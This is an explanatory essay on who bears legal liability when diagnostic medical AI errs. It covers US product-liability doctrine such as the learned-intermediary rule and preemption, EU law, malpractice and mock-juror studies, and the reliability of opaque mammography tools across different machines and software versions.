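HeartWise therefore got much of what the rule would have given it without having to show that it had adequately warned the doctors. The justices did not have to consider whether HeartWise had told the clinic which ages the program suited. A doctor can act on an age limit without knowing how the software works. If Alicia had based her case on a missing age limit, the justices would have found the rule hard to avoid, and it might have helped her.

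The court gave another reason that could matter more for AI. Alabama's malpractice statute covers claims about diagnosis and treatment, and both sides agreed that it did not apply to HeartWise. The justices concluded that the company could not be at fault for errors in diagnosis or treatment. This reasoning works against patients, because the more a complaint describes the software as having made a diagnosis, the more the claim resembles malpractice, which a software company may be legally unable to commit.

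No court seems to have applied the learned-intermediary rule to diagnostic AI yet. Two suits from 2026 come fairly close, but both concern surgery. Law360's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports on a Texas woman who blames AI-guided surgical tools for a grave injury. In February the parties were still disputing what evidence they had to hand over. Mealey's *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (2026) reports that in July a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed some claims against the maker of a robotic navigation system and let the injured man amend his complaint.

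The rule itself remains strong. Eric Hudson, who writes for the same defence blog as Bexis, describes a 2026 Alabama case, *McCrackin v. Rex Medical*, in which a federal judge applied the rule to permanently dismiss a patient's warning claims before the parties had gathered any evidence.

### Do the reasons for the rule still hold?

Duffourc and Gerke imagine an AI that predicts why an emergency patient cannot breathe. It wrongly predicts pneumonia, the physician treats the patient for that, and the patient, who has heart failure, is injured. They think the developer could well succeed with the learned-intermediary defence, and would have a better chance than the developer of unsupervised software, because a physician oversees this system. They also say the physician could not check the prediction before acting on it, so the physician may not have been negligent either, and the patient could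 be unable to sue anyone successfully.

This forecast of what courts will do depends more on the doctor's position than on anything the doctor could have done. Whether courts would be right depends on the reasons they have given for the learned-intermediary rule.

The first is the doctor's expertise. Winston & Strawn, a firm that defends manufacturers, argues in *A New Intermediary* (2025) that AI could even strengthen the rule. Doctors already know more about medicines than patients do, the firm says, and AI adds to that knowledge. It also says the case for the rule is stronger when the software and the doctor recommend the same thing. The article is about drug makers, who warn doctors about the drug and not the software, so it supports developers only indirectly. Agreement also strengthens the case only if the doctor has formed an independent opinion. The radiologists in the German Transpara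 study had formed one before they saw a score, but the emergency doctor in Duffourc and Gerke's example had not.

*From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article about misdiagnosis with generative AI, argues against applying the rule. It says the rule presumes that clinicians are good at spotting problems, but a busy clinician is less able than the developer to detect a failure when a language model backs a wrong answer with fluent but invented evidence. This is persuasive for language models, but less so for mammography, where the radiologist can check the image. The rule's critics are not the only ones with this worry. In 2018 Bexis, who defends drug and device makers, predicted that AI would become a "black box" whose workings doctors could no longer follow, and that they would have to rely on its recommendations.

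*Stone*, the Thorazine case, supports extending the rule to diagnostic AI because it applied the rule to jaundice that no doctor could predict. A doctor can weigh an AI's error rate against its benefits, as with the known danger of a drug. But in drug cases the doctor can usually notice the harm once it begins. Jaundice is visible, and the doctors in *Sterling* could have watched for eye damage. When software misses a cancer, there may be no sign of the error for years. A doctor who can neither predict nor notice the error can do less to protect the patient than the doctors in those cases could.

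The rule also assumes that the doctor knows the patient, and that assumption fits diagnostic software better. Joshua Sampson's clinic knew his age and had his history forms, and according to Salloum that should have been enough to keep him out of the program. The clinic didn't need to understand the software to exclude him. Doctors can likewise follow any warning about which patients a tool suits without understanding how it works. In an emergency the doctor may know very little about the patient, but that is equally true when the doctor is giving drugs.

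The premise that the doctor makes the choice is weaker. A doctor chooses a patient's drug, but a hospital usually chooses the software and when in their work doctors see its output. *Beyond Automation*, an article on responsibility in AI-assisted care, observes that proper oversight may depend on arrangements the individual clinician doesn't control. Duffourc and Gerke conclude from *Taylor*, the surgical robot case, that a developer that warns the doctors may still be liable for failing to warn the hospital that bought the system.

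Some software gives results that no doctor reviews. In another of Duffourc and Gerke's examples, an AI reads head scans on its own. Patients with a positive result go to a specialist, but no human looks at the negative scans. The AI misses something, and the patient is injured. Duffourc and Gerke think the rule might still protect the developer, because a health-care provider received the warnings and decided to use the system. That is hard to reconcile with *Davis*, the polio vaccine case, in which a warning to the local medical society was not enough because no doctor weighed the risk for each patient. A hospital that buys software likewise makes one decision for all its patients.

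Courts also used to say that manufacturers had no practical way of reaching patients. Developers of hospital software could reach them fairly easily, for instance through a notice that the hospital hands out with the consent form. It is less clear what patients would do with the warning. A woman who learns that the software misses some cancers could ask for a second human reading, if the hospital offers one, but she is even less able than her doctor to judge her own result. Doubts about the doctor are therefore a better argument for warning the hospital, or for holding developers responsible for how they design the software, than for warning the patient.

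Lawyers on both sides largely agree that the learned-intermediary rule does not fit tools that patients use by themselves. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the rule loses its basis when a chatbot advises a patient directly, because no clinician stands in between. Lanphear discusses six defences for the makers of consumer health tools and does not include the rule.

When a clinician uses the software, Etkin and Joralemon say only that the rule "may still shield" the developer, and they attribute the doubt about opaque systems to Charlotte Tschider. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, Tschider (2025) warns that injured patients are more likely to go without compensation when courts defer to the FDA's decisions and to physicians' expertise. She thinks courts are prone to defer in this way, and she objects to it. Most of the scholars and defence lawyers therefore expect the rule to protect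 developers when a doctor is involved, but they disagree about whether it should.

### How much would a developer have to say?

The rule protects a developer only if its warning was adequate, so the protection depends on what counts as an adequate warning for a system whose individual errors nobody can foresee. Duffourc and Gerke suggest that the standard may be low. If the developer of the scan-reading AI has warned that some reports will be wrong, it will probably not be liable for failing to predict the particular error that hurt this patient. It would also have to warn about any specific weakness it knew of, including one it learned of after the sale. Manufacturers must also keep reviewing research and reports of harm to make sure their warnings remain adequate.

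Under *Blackburn*, a duty to warn can include instructions for reducing the risk. If a developer warned only that its software "may be inaccurate," a patient could argue that this was no more useful than "periodically" was on the Lialda label, and that the developer should have said in which patients the tool fails and what a doctor should do about it. It is unclear whether courts outside Alabama would accept this argument.

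Updates also make the rule harder to apply to software, because a developer can change a program after the doctor has learned how it behaves, whereas a drug label describes the same chemical from year to year. Eric Alexander, a defence lawyer whose forecasts Holland & Knight summarise, predicts that changing software will require courts to adapt doctrines including the learned-intermediary rule and the duty to warn after a sale.

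The rule does not protect a developer against a claim that it designed the software badly. Duffourc and Gerke think such a claim could succeed if the developer chose poor training data or tested the system on the wrong population. Otherwise the claim is hard to win. Most courts weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, and the developer can argue that the features that make the system unpredictable also make it accurate. The patient may have to show that a safer design was available when the developer put the system on the market, which is expensive and requires experts and access to the developer's records. A patient who loses a failure-to-warn claim may therefore have no realistic claim left.

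### When federal law blocks the claim

The learned-intermediary rule matters only if state law applies. A clause Congress added to medical device law in 1976 bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, as quoted in National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence*. A jury verdict can amount to such a requirement, because jurors who find that a label should have carried another warning are in effect requiring the manufacturer to change it. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces a state claim in this way.

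Whether preemption applies depends on how the device reached the market, as two Supreme Court cases involving the manufacturer Medtronic show. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient's claims over a pacemaker proceed because the device had come through the 510(k) route. A finding that a device is equivalent to an older one is little evidence of how safe either device is, and it does not commit the manufacturer to a particular federal standard for its own product.

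*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review process for devices. In that process, the agency reviews evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and the manufacturer may not change the approved design or label without permission. The Court treated these conditions as federal requirements and held that the preemption clause blocked the patient's claims.

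Preemption protects hardly any developers of diagnostic AI from state-law claims, because nearly all authorised AI devices came through the 510(k) route rather than premarket approval. Duffourc and Gerke conclude that preemption will probably be unavailable to those developers. Software that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device does not go through premarket approval either. Most developers will therefore have to defend against failure-to-warn claims under state law, which makes the learned-intermediary rule more valuable to them than to the maker of an implant with premarket approval.

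For the few systems that do get premarket approval, preemption can defeat a warning claim even if the developer told the doctor nothing useful, so a jury may never consider whether the warning was adequate. In an earlier article, Tschider argued that the FDA had not dealt effectively with the safety of AI systems, and that patients should be able to sue where regulation fails to reduce the risk. Horvath, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, adds that the FDA has limited power to make manufacturers produce information about risk. If nobody produces that information, neither the agency nor the doctor can act on it.

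Premarket approval costs developers more and takes longer than the easier route, but it protects them from many lawsuits. Because so many AI devices qualify for the easier route, few developers have had reason to seek premarket approval.

### Europe's different starting point

The European Union has settled by legislation whether software is a product. Its 1985 directive on defective products covered "movables", and most scholars thought this left out software unless it came inside a physical object. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, even when the developer supplies it as a service. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so older systems remain under the old law. Developers cannot exclude liability under the new directive by contract. Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug Device Developments of 2025* (2025), another defence-side assessment,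 predicts that the directive will make claims against manufacturers easier in most respects.

Duffourc and Gerke studied the directive while it was still a proposal. Under that version, a patient who had shown that her claim was plausible could ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence, which would ease the problem that makes American design claims so expensive. The court could also consider that a system keeps learning after its release, or that the developer failed to supply an update that would have prevented the error.

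A comparison of American and European law lists the learned-intermediary rule among the American defences but not the European ones. European courts ask what safety people are entitled to expect, and the EU's highest court has called those expectations "particularly high" for devices that vulnerable patients depend on. A developer can still point to what it told doctors, but warning the doctor does not by itself fulfil its duty to the patient.

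The doctor still affects the outcome. Duffourc and Gerke think the mistaken pneumonia prediction might not count as a defect under the proposal if the developer could neither predict nor control it. They add that a doctor's involvement makes a defect harder to establish because it puts the result further from the developer's control.

A companion proposal on negligence, which the European Commission has since withdrawn, would have helped patients prove that someone's fault had caused an AI's wrong output. The Commission saw no need for such help when software only advises and a physician makes the final decision, because it assumed the physician can check the advice. Duffourc and Gerke object that a physician cannot always check it, particularly when the patient needs treatment at once or the system has found a pattern that no human can see.

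## How does malpractice law treat a doctor who follows or overrides the software?

A patient who cannot win against the developer may still sue the doctor for malpractice, or professional negligence. She must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, the care a competent doctor in the same specialty would give, and that this caused her injury. American doctors are liable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, according to *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) from the managed-care journal AJMC. It is less clear how the software's advice changes what a court expects of a competent doctor.

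### Eight combinations

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) imagined a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses AI to recommend a dose of chemotherapy. The AI recommends either the standard dose or a much higher one, its recommendation is right or wrong, and the doctor follows or overrides it, which gives eight combinations.

| AI recommends | AI is | Doctor | Patient | Is the doctor liable today? |
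|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Overrides | Harmed | Probably |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | Probably not |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Overrides | Does well | No |
| Higher dose | Right | Follows | Does well | No |
| Higher dose | Right | Overrides | Harmed | Probably not, but this could change |
| Higher dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | Probably, but this could change |
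| Higher dose | Wrong | Overrides | Does well | No |

In four of the combinations the patient does well and has nothing to sue over. In the other four, a doctor who gave the standard dose is usually not liable, even if the AI correctly recommended the higher one, while a doctor who gave the higher dose is probably liable, even if the AI recommended it.

A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore follow the AI when it recommends standard care and ignore it otherwise. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the conclusion that the safest way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool". Used this way, the AI may still remind a hurried doctor of the standard treatment, but if its advice is sometimes better than standard care, patients lose that benefit.

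Two of the results could change as AI becomes part of ordinary practice. A court might excuse a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation of the higher dose, because competent colleagues would have followed it too. A court might also hold a doctor liable for overriding a correct recommendation of that dose. The first change will probably come before the second, because American courts commonly protect doctors who follow the practice of a respectable minority of the profession. This doctrine would protect early users of AI once enough respected doctors used it too, and would also protect doctors who kept to the old dose after most others had stopped using it.

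The scheme is harder to apply to diagnosis. An oncologist can look up the standard dose, but a radiologist can't look up whether a particular mammogram shows cancer. The standard of care is a competent reading of the image. A radiologist who overrides a correct flag therefore can't cite a standard answer in defence, and the patient's lawyer can use the flag as evidence that the tumour was visible.

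### What mock jurors made of the dose

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the four combinations in which the patient comes to harm. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. They excluded about a third, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, and analysed the remaining 1,356 responses. Each person read one version of the cancer case and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

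When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants gave doctors who followed it an average score of 5.77 and doctors who overrode it 3.87. The law would also favour the doctor who followed. When the AI recommended the higher dose, doctors who followed it scored 5.09 and doctors who overrode it scored 4.55, although the law protects the one who overrode. Participants departed from present law only in these two higher-dose combinations, where the law might change. The higher-dose difference was small, however, and both scores were above the midpoint of the scale.

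Because the patient was always harmed, every doctor who overrode the AI had rejected correct advice. The participants may have objected to the rejection of correct advice more than to the act of overriding. Real jurors would also mostly see overrides that ended badly, since patients seldom sue when one turns out well. But they would also hear expert witnesses for each side, and most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury.

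Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the same experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The Americans again gave the highest rating to doctors who followed standard advice and the lowest to those who overrode it, but the gap shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. Their ratings no longer differed significantly between doctors who followed advice to give the higher dose and those who overrode it. The question's wording had changed slightly, so the smaller gap may not reflect a change in attitudes.

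The researchers included physicians because German judges rely heavily on the medical experts they appoint. The physicians rated following the AI's unusual advice about as reasonable as following its standard advice. If court experts think the same way, a German doctor who follows the software may be safer than the scheme suggests. But the physicians in the sample came from four academic hospitals, and few may have served as court experts.

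### When the software finds what the radiologist missed

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a study closer to diagnostic AI, led by Brown's Michael Bernstein. More than 1,300 laypeople considered two imaginary lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. Some heard nothing about it, some heard that the AI had missed the abnormality too, and others heard that the AI had found it. Some also learned its error rates.

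In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found the bleed. The AI's disagreement hurt the radiologist much more than its agreement helped.

When participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, the share who sided with the patient after both the radiologist and the AI missed an abnormality fell from half to a third. Bernstein says that knowing about the AI's mistakes also makes people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. A jury that knew how often Transpara's highest scores were false alarms in Germany might be more lenient toward a radiologist who dismissed one. A developer that discloses such figures may therefore help a doctor in court.

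Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment by the same group, in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, with the flag already showing, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so the jurors were apparently giving credit for the independent first reading.

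Unlike the German radiologists, an American radiologist who sees Transpara's score during the reading has no separate first opinion to show a jury. According to AJMC's (2026) report on the study, it is not yet clear whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

### Is it negligent to disagree with a more accurate machine?

Under the *Bolam* test, established in English law in 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor does not breach this standard merely by declining to defer to a machine that is more accurate than the average physician.

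One of Berz's reasons is that a tool can be more accurate overall and still fail patients from minority groups or with rare conditions. Another is that a tool more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than the doctor in question. The first reason is stronger, because the second could help only a doctor who is better than average. English law measures doctors against an objective standard, as Berz explains, so a below-average doctor cannot use the second reason as an excuse.

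Berz would expect a doctor to follow an AI's output, or give a good reason for not doing so, only if the use is lawful and a body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the National Health Service (NHS), has endorsed the tool. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced the output. A doctor who then departs from it needs evidence, not just unease. The evidence might be that the patient differs from those the tool was built for.

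On this view, a doctor can override a fully opaque system with fairly low legal risk, because nobody can explain its output. Berz thinks aids such as heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the result, can make even complex models understandable enough. Her argument for a duty to follow such models therefore depends on how well those aids explain the output.

Following an opaque output is riskier. A doctor who uses an endorsed tool starts in a good legal position, but may still be negligent for using it outside its intended purpose or ignoring evidence that contradicts its output. If the patient's life is at stake and nobody can explain the output, the doctor may have to order conventional tests before relying on it. Berz also warns that a court may draw conclusions against a defendant who should have kept records of the AI's output but did not.

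The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes legal statements on new technology, takes a view less favourable to doctors. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) summarises its position. Professionals who do not understand a tool well enough may find it hard to show that they used it with reasonable care. But a radiologist might also face criticism for not using an AI that is good at finding tumours. A patient's lawyer could make either argument if the tool is effective but opaque.

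In England, the *Bolam* and *Bolitho* tests for negligence still govern, but no case has clarified how they apply to AI, according to *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* from NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article that says NHS Resolution has received the first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

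### Who takes the blame

Many doctors and lawyers object that malpractice law makes doctors take the blame for systems they do not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the radiology experiments, told AJMC that software companies usually have little legal exposure, which leaves practitioners "holding the bag".

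Organisations that defend British doctors make the same complaint. The Medical Protection Society argues that doctors should not automatically absorb liability for tools that others developed, supplied or implemented, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. MDDUS's *AI in the NHS must support doctors* warns against transferring new risks to doctors. Both organisations have an obvious interest in limiting doctors' liability, but the hospital usually chooses the software.

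An experiment offers some support for the charge. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 American mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and a generative AI system. A third of them put some of the blame on the AI. After the researchers explained that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, these jurors often shifted that blame to the user and the victim. Jurors could not assign fault to a developer separately, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have blamed one instead.

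A doctor who is blamed for an error does not always pay the damages. In England, an NHS trust has its own duty to patients, which it cannot hand over to a doctor or a software company, and NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims. Hospital doctors there may worry more about their reputations and their regulator, the General Medical Council, than about damages. The Council has reportedly received referrals about the misuse of AI. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, and a hospital is less likely to be liable for their mistakes than for those of its employees.

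The usual reply is that responsibility keeps doctors attentive. Berz similarly warns that, without clear accountability, decisions may pass from clinicians to opaque systems shaped by commercial incentives. A doctor who may have to justify a diagnosis has a reason to examine the patient, read the image first and check that the tool suits the case. Doctors can do all of this without understanding the software, so it seems fair to hold them responsible for these steps.

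The threat of a lawsuit cannot help a doctor detect an error that leaves no visible sign. Nor does greater liability necessarily make doctors check the software more carefully. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which physicians may use AI too little when liability is moderate and too much when it is high, because high liability also gives the AI company a reason to make its product more accurate. The model does not measure what real doctors do.

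### What happens to the override

If a radiologist follows a false alarm, the patient may undergo unnecessary tests but will seldom be injured seriously enough to sue. A radiologist who overrides a correct flag, however, may face a jury that knows the software was right. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that a mistaken disagreement with AI "will be used against you". He added that when radiologists defer to the software, patients suffer anxiety and extra tests.

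Radiologists who feared a lawsuit over each dismissed flag would presumably recall many more women than the German panel did, but nobody has yet shown that this happens. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the idea that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

The mock jurors were no harsher on a radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, and they were more lenient when they knew how often its all-clears were wrong. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives radiologists little extra reason to question a low score, even though their own reading may be the only way to catch a cancer the AI missed.

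The pressure to follow an AI's treatment advice depends on what it recommends. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that a doctor who overrules advice to give standard care would need to firmly believe that another treatment was significantly better. Their results suggest that doctors have more freedom to choose when the advice is unusual. But doctors may not feel that free. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a physician who had testified in a malpractice case said that following a tool's advice to depart from professional guidelines carried the same legal risk as following a colleague's advice to do so.

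Most doctors say they would trust their own or a colleague's judgement if it conflicted with the AI's, according to *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians' attitudes. This may overstate their willingness to override the AI, because self-reports are weaker evidence than experiments that measure how often doctors accept wrong outputs.

All ten physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) feared that relying on AI without thinking could amount to negligence, and one also worried about how documenting a decision to accept or reject its advice would affect liability. NHS Resolution advises organisations to document any reasons for following or overriding AI. A good reason recorded at the time should help the doctor's defence, but if an override turns out to be wrong, the note also shows that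 the doctor saw the AI's advice and rejected it.

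## Must a doctor understand how a tool works to judge its output?

Doctors who record why they followed or overrode an opaque output can cite facts about the patient, the image or the tool's past accuracy, but they can't explain how the tool reached its answer. Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody can fully explain, which is a reason to doubt some critics' view that doctors who lack this knowledge can't judge the output at all.

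### The argument from aspirin

Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. *The Latent Space Hypothesis* (2025) gives other examples: general anaesthesia, the diabetes drug metformin and electroconvulsive therapy, which Michelle Himes received.

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this history to defend opaque AI. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) reconstruct his argument in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* Knowledge about a drug is often just an association between taking it and getting better, with little theory and no known mechanism. Medicine therefore relies on testing, since a randomised trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why. Machine learning models are also opaque and find associations without theory. On this argument, developers should test them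 in much the same way, and doctors can rely on the ones that pass.

London also thinks that demanding explanations can hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to understand, but trials eventually showed that it was false. If an opaque program finds more cancers than a transparent one, a hospital that insists on transparency will miss some of those cancers, and the explanation it gets may still be wrong.

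Human judgement is not fully open to inspection either. Schweikart (2021), in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*, describes the argument that people can give reasons for a conclusion but cannot explain the complex process behind it. A radiologist may say that a mass looks suspicious because of its jagged edge, but a colleague cannot confirm that the edge prompted the suspicion.

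In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors may trust a result if the program behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, a view they call computational reliabilism. Doctors can use evidence of this reliability without seeing inside the program. The evidence can come from comparing the program's results with known answers and experimental data, checking whether a result is merely an artefact of the model, looking at past successes and failures, and asking experts.

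Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations add much. If a second program draws a heat map to explain the first program's score, the radiologist needs a reason to believe that the heat map is accurate, and the second program may be as hard to inspect as the first. This is a problem for Berz, who thinks heat maps can make complex models understandable enough for a court to expect doctors to follow them. But researchers could test how faithful the heat maps are, and by Durán and Jongsma's standard, good results on those tests would be a reason to trust them.

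A language model's explanation comes as fluent prose. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that clinicians who mistake this written reasoning for how the model actually reached its output may wrongly believe they understand the tool.

### The same program on a different machine

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that aspirin works the same way year after year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a program that stays the same can go wrong when its surroundings change. They imagine one that has correctly learned to diagnose more severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes, but the program doesn't adjust. It now overestimates the danger to people from that area, and some of them have unnecessary surgery. The surgery hides the mistake, because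 nobody can tell that a removed tumour would never have become a threat. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three models of X-ray machine. With the same cut-off score for all three, the program flagged 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% of those on the Philips machine. The cancers on the Philips machine were apparently no harder to see, since radiologists working without AI had found 94.3% of them.

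Only 35 of the cancers came from the Philips machine, so the figure is uncertain. But the program's scores were also generally lower on that machine, with a median of 3, compared with 10 on the Siemens and 8 on the GE. Lowering the cut-off for the Philips machine raised the share of cancers flagged to only 77.1%. An executive at the developer, iCAD, said that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had published no detailed account of them.

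A hospital can also change a tool's performance without changing the AI. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of women an AI would have recalled roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), researchers ran Google's program silently alongside normal care at two London screening services in 2023, with cut-offs based on older data. The program would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to reset the cut-offs after about two weeks.

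Updates to the AI matter too. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian exams. Version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of the screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a radiologist who had learned how the old version behaved would have had to learn how the new one did.

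An AI tool can still perform well in a new place. In an earlier part of their study, Kelly and colleagues tested Google's program on 115,973 women from five British screening services, and it stayed accurate at all five. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found some decline outside the original setting in all six studies it covered. In one, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%, but in another, specificity fell from 94% to 70% when researchers tried the tool on older trauma patients. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that the way staff take a mammogram affects radiologists' readings as well as AI's.

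These findings are a reason not to trust a tool just because it did well in a trial elsewhere, but they do not show that doctors need to understand how it works. London already calls for testing a tool for each use. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that even a drug is useful only with the right dose, schedule and patients, and that trials work out this combination. They distinguish a product's reliability in the setting where researchers tested it from its reliability in a new setting. To decide whether trial results apply to a new patient, a prescriber judges whether that patient resembles the people in the trials.

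For diagnostic AI, the comparison has to include the scanner, the software versions and the cut-off. A radiologist can see that a patient is unusually young, but may not know that technicians upgraded the X-ray machine last week. The hospital is better placed to track such changes and retest the tool when they happen.

Opacity does make it harder to predict when a tool will become less accurate. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a program that learns to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as fever and loss of smell. Once the virus mutates and those symptoms become less common, the program gets worse. Someone who knew which symptoms it relied on could have predicted this. With an opaque program, the hospital may discover the problem only by checking for errors after they begin.

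### The record and the individual patient

Suppose a hospital has checked its tool on its own patients and found that the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The positive predictive value still depends on how common the disease is. The table compares 1,000 patients in a clinic where one in ten has the disease with 1,000 in a clinic where one in a hundred does.

| | One in ten has the disease | One in a hundred has the disease |
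|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Patients with the disease whom the tool flags | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 990 |
| Healthy patients whom the tool flags | 90 | 99 |
| All flagged patients | 180 | 108 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | about 8% |

As a formula, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

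A doctor who has the tool's record and the local prevalence can do this sum without knowing how the model works. The doctor can also work out how likely an unflagged patient is to have the disease. In the first clinic, 10 of the 820 unflagged patients have it, or about 1.2%. In the second, 1 of the 892 does, or about 0.1%.

The track record has to come from the machine the radiologist is using, though. Blum and colleagues' figures imply that, with the shared cut-off, about 2% of the women flagged on the Siemens machine had cancer, compared with about 8% on the Philips machine. A flag was therefore stronger evidence of cancer on the Philips machine, while an all-clear was less reassuring. A radiologist who relied on the program's average performance across all three machines would have misjudged both kinds of result.

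Even with perfect figures, the calculation gives every flagged patient the same probability of disease. In the second clinic, 9 of the 108 flagged patients have the disease, and the doctor cannot tell from the record which 9. Durán and Jongsma's rule justifies a doctor's general confidence in a tool, but a doctor in this clinic should have little confidence in any one flag, because eleven in twelve are wrong. The tool may still be reliable in the sense that its error rates are stable and well known.

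The two versions of Transpara show how little an overall record may reveal about one person. Among the Norwegian exams with the top score, 5.4% under the old version and 5.5% under the new one belonged to women whose cancers screening had found. Yet 58 of the women with such cancers got the top score only from the new version and 11 got it only from the old one, so the update was better overall but worse for those 11. The versions also disagreed about 47 of the 200 cancers that surfaced between screenings. The new version raised 23 of them to the top score and moved 24 down from it. A radiologist who knew both overall records could not have told from them which version was right about a particular woman.

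A more detailed record helps up to a point. Gitau warns that average accuracy can hide a group in which the tool fails, such as the abnormal plasma cells most common in aggressive myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. If the developer reports accuracy for each cell type, the pathologist can take more care with the types the tool handles badly.

The tool can also attach a probability to each output. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability turn out as predicted. Gitau notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so someone has to check the calibration, and suggests leaving the most uncertain cases unclassified. A calibrated probability is more useful than a plain flag because it separates doubtful cases from likely ones, but it still describes a group. If ten patients each have a 70% probability of disease, about three do not have it, and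 the doctor needs other information to identify them.

### What a doctor can add

The doctor has information about the patient that the tool may lack. Suppose a patient in the second clinic has a family history that puts her in a group where one in ten people have the disease. If the tool is as accurate in that group as in others, the first column of the table applies to her, and a flag means a 50% chance of disease instead of 8%.

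A doctor can reasonably raise a tool's estimate because of family history only if the tool has not already taken that history into account. A program that analyses only the mammogram has not, but a risk score built on patient records might have, in which case the doctor would count the same fact twice. A list of what goes into the score would show the doctor where this could happen. To correct for it properly, the doctor would also need to know how much each item affects the score, which an opaque model does not show.

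A doctor can learn more from further tests. If the 108 flagged patients took a second test that was also 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first tool's, it would be positive for about 8 of the 9 patients with the disease and about 10 of the 99 healthy ones. A patient with two positive results would then have about a 45% chance of disease. If the second test made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance would stay at 8%.

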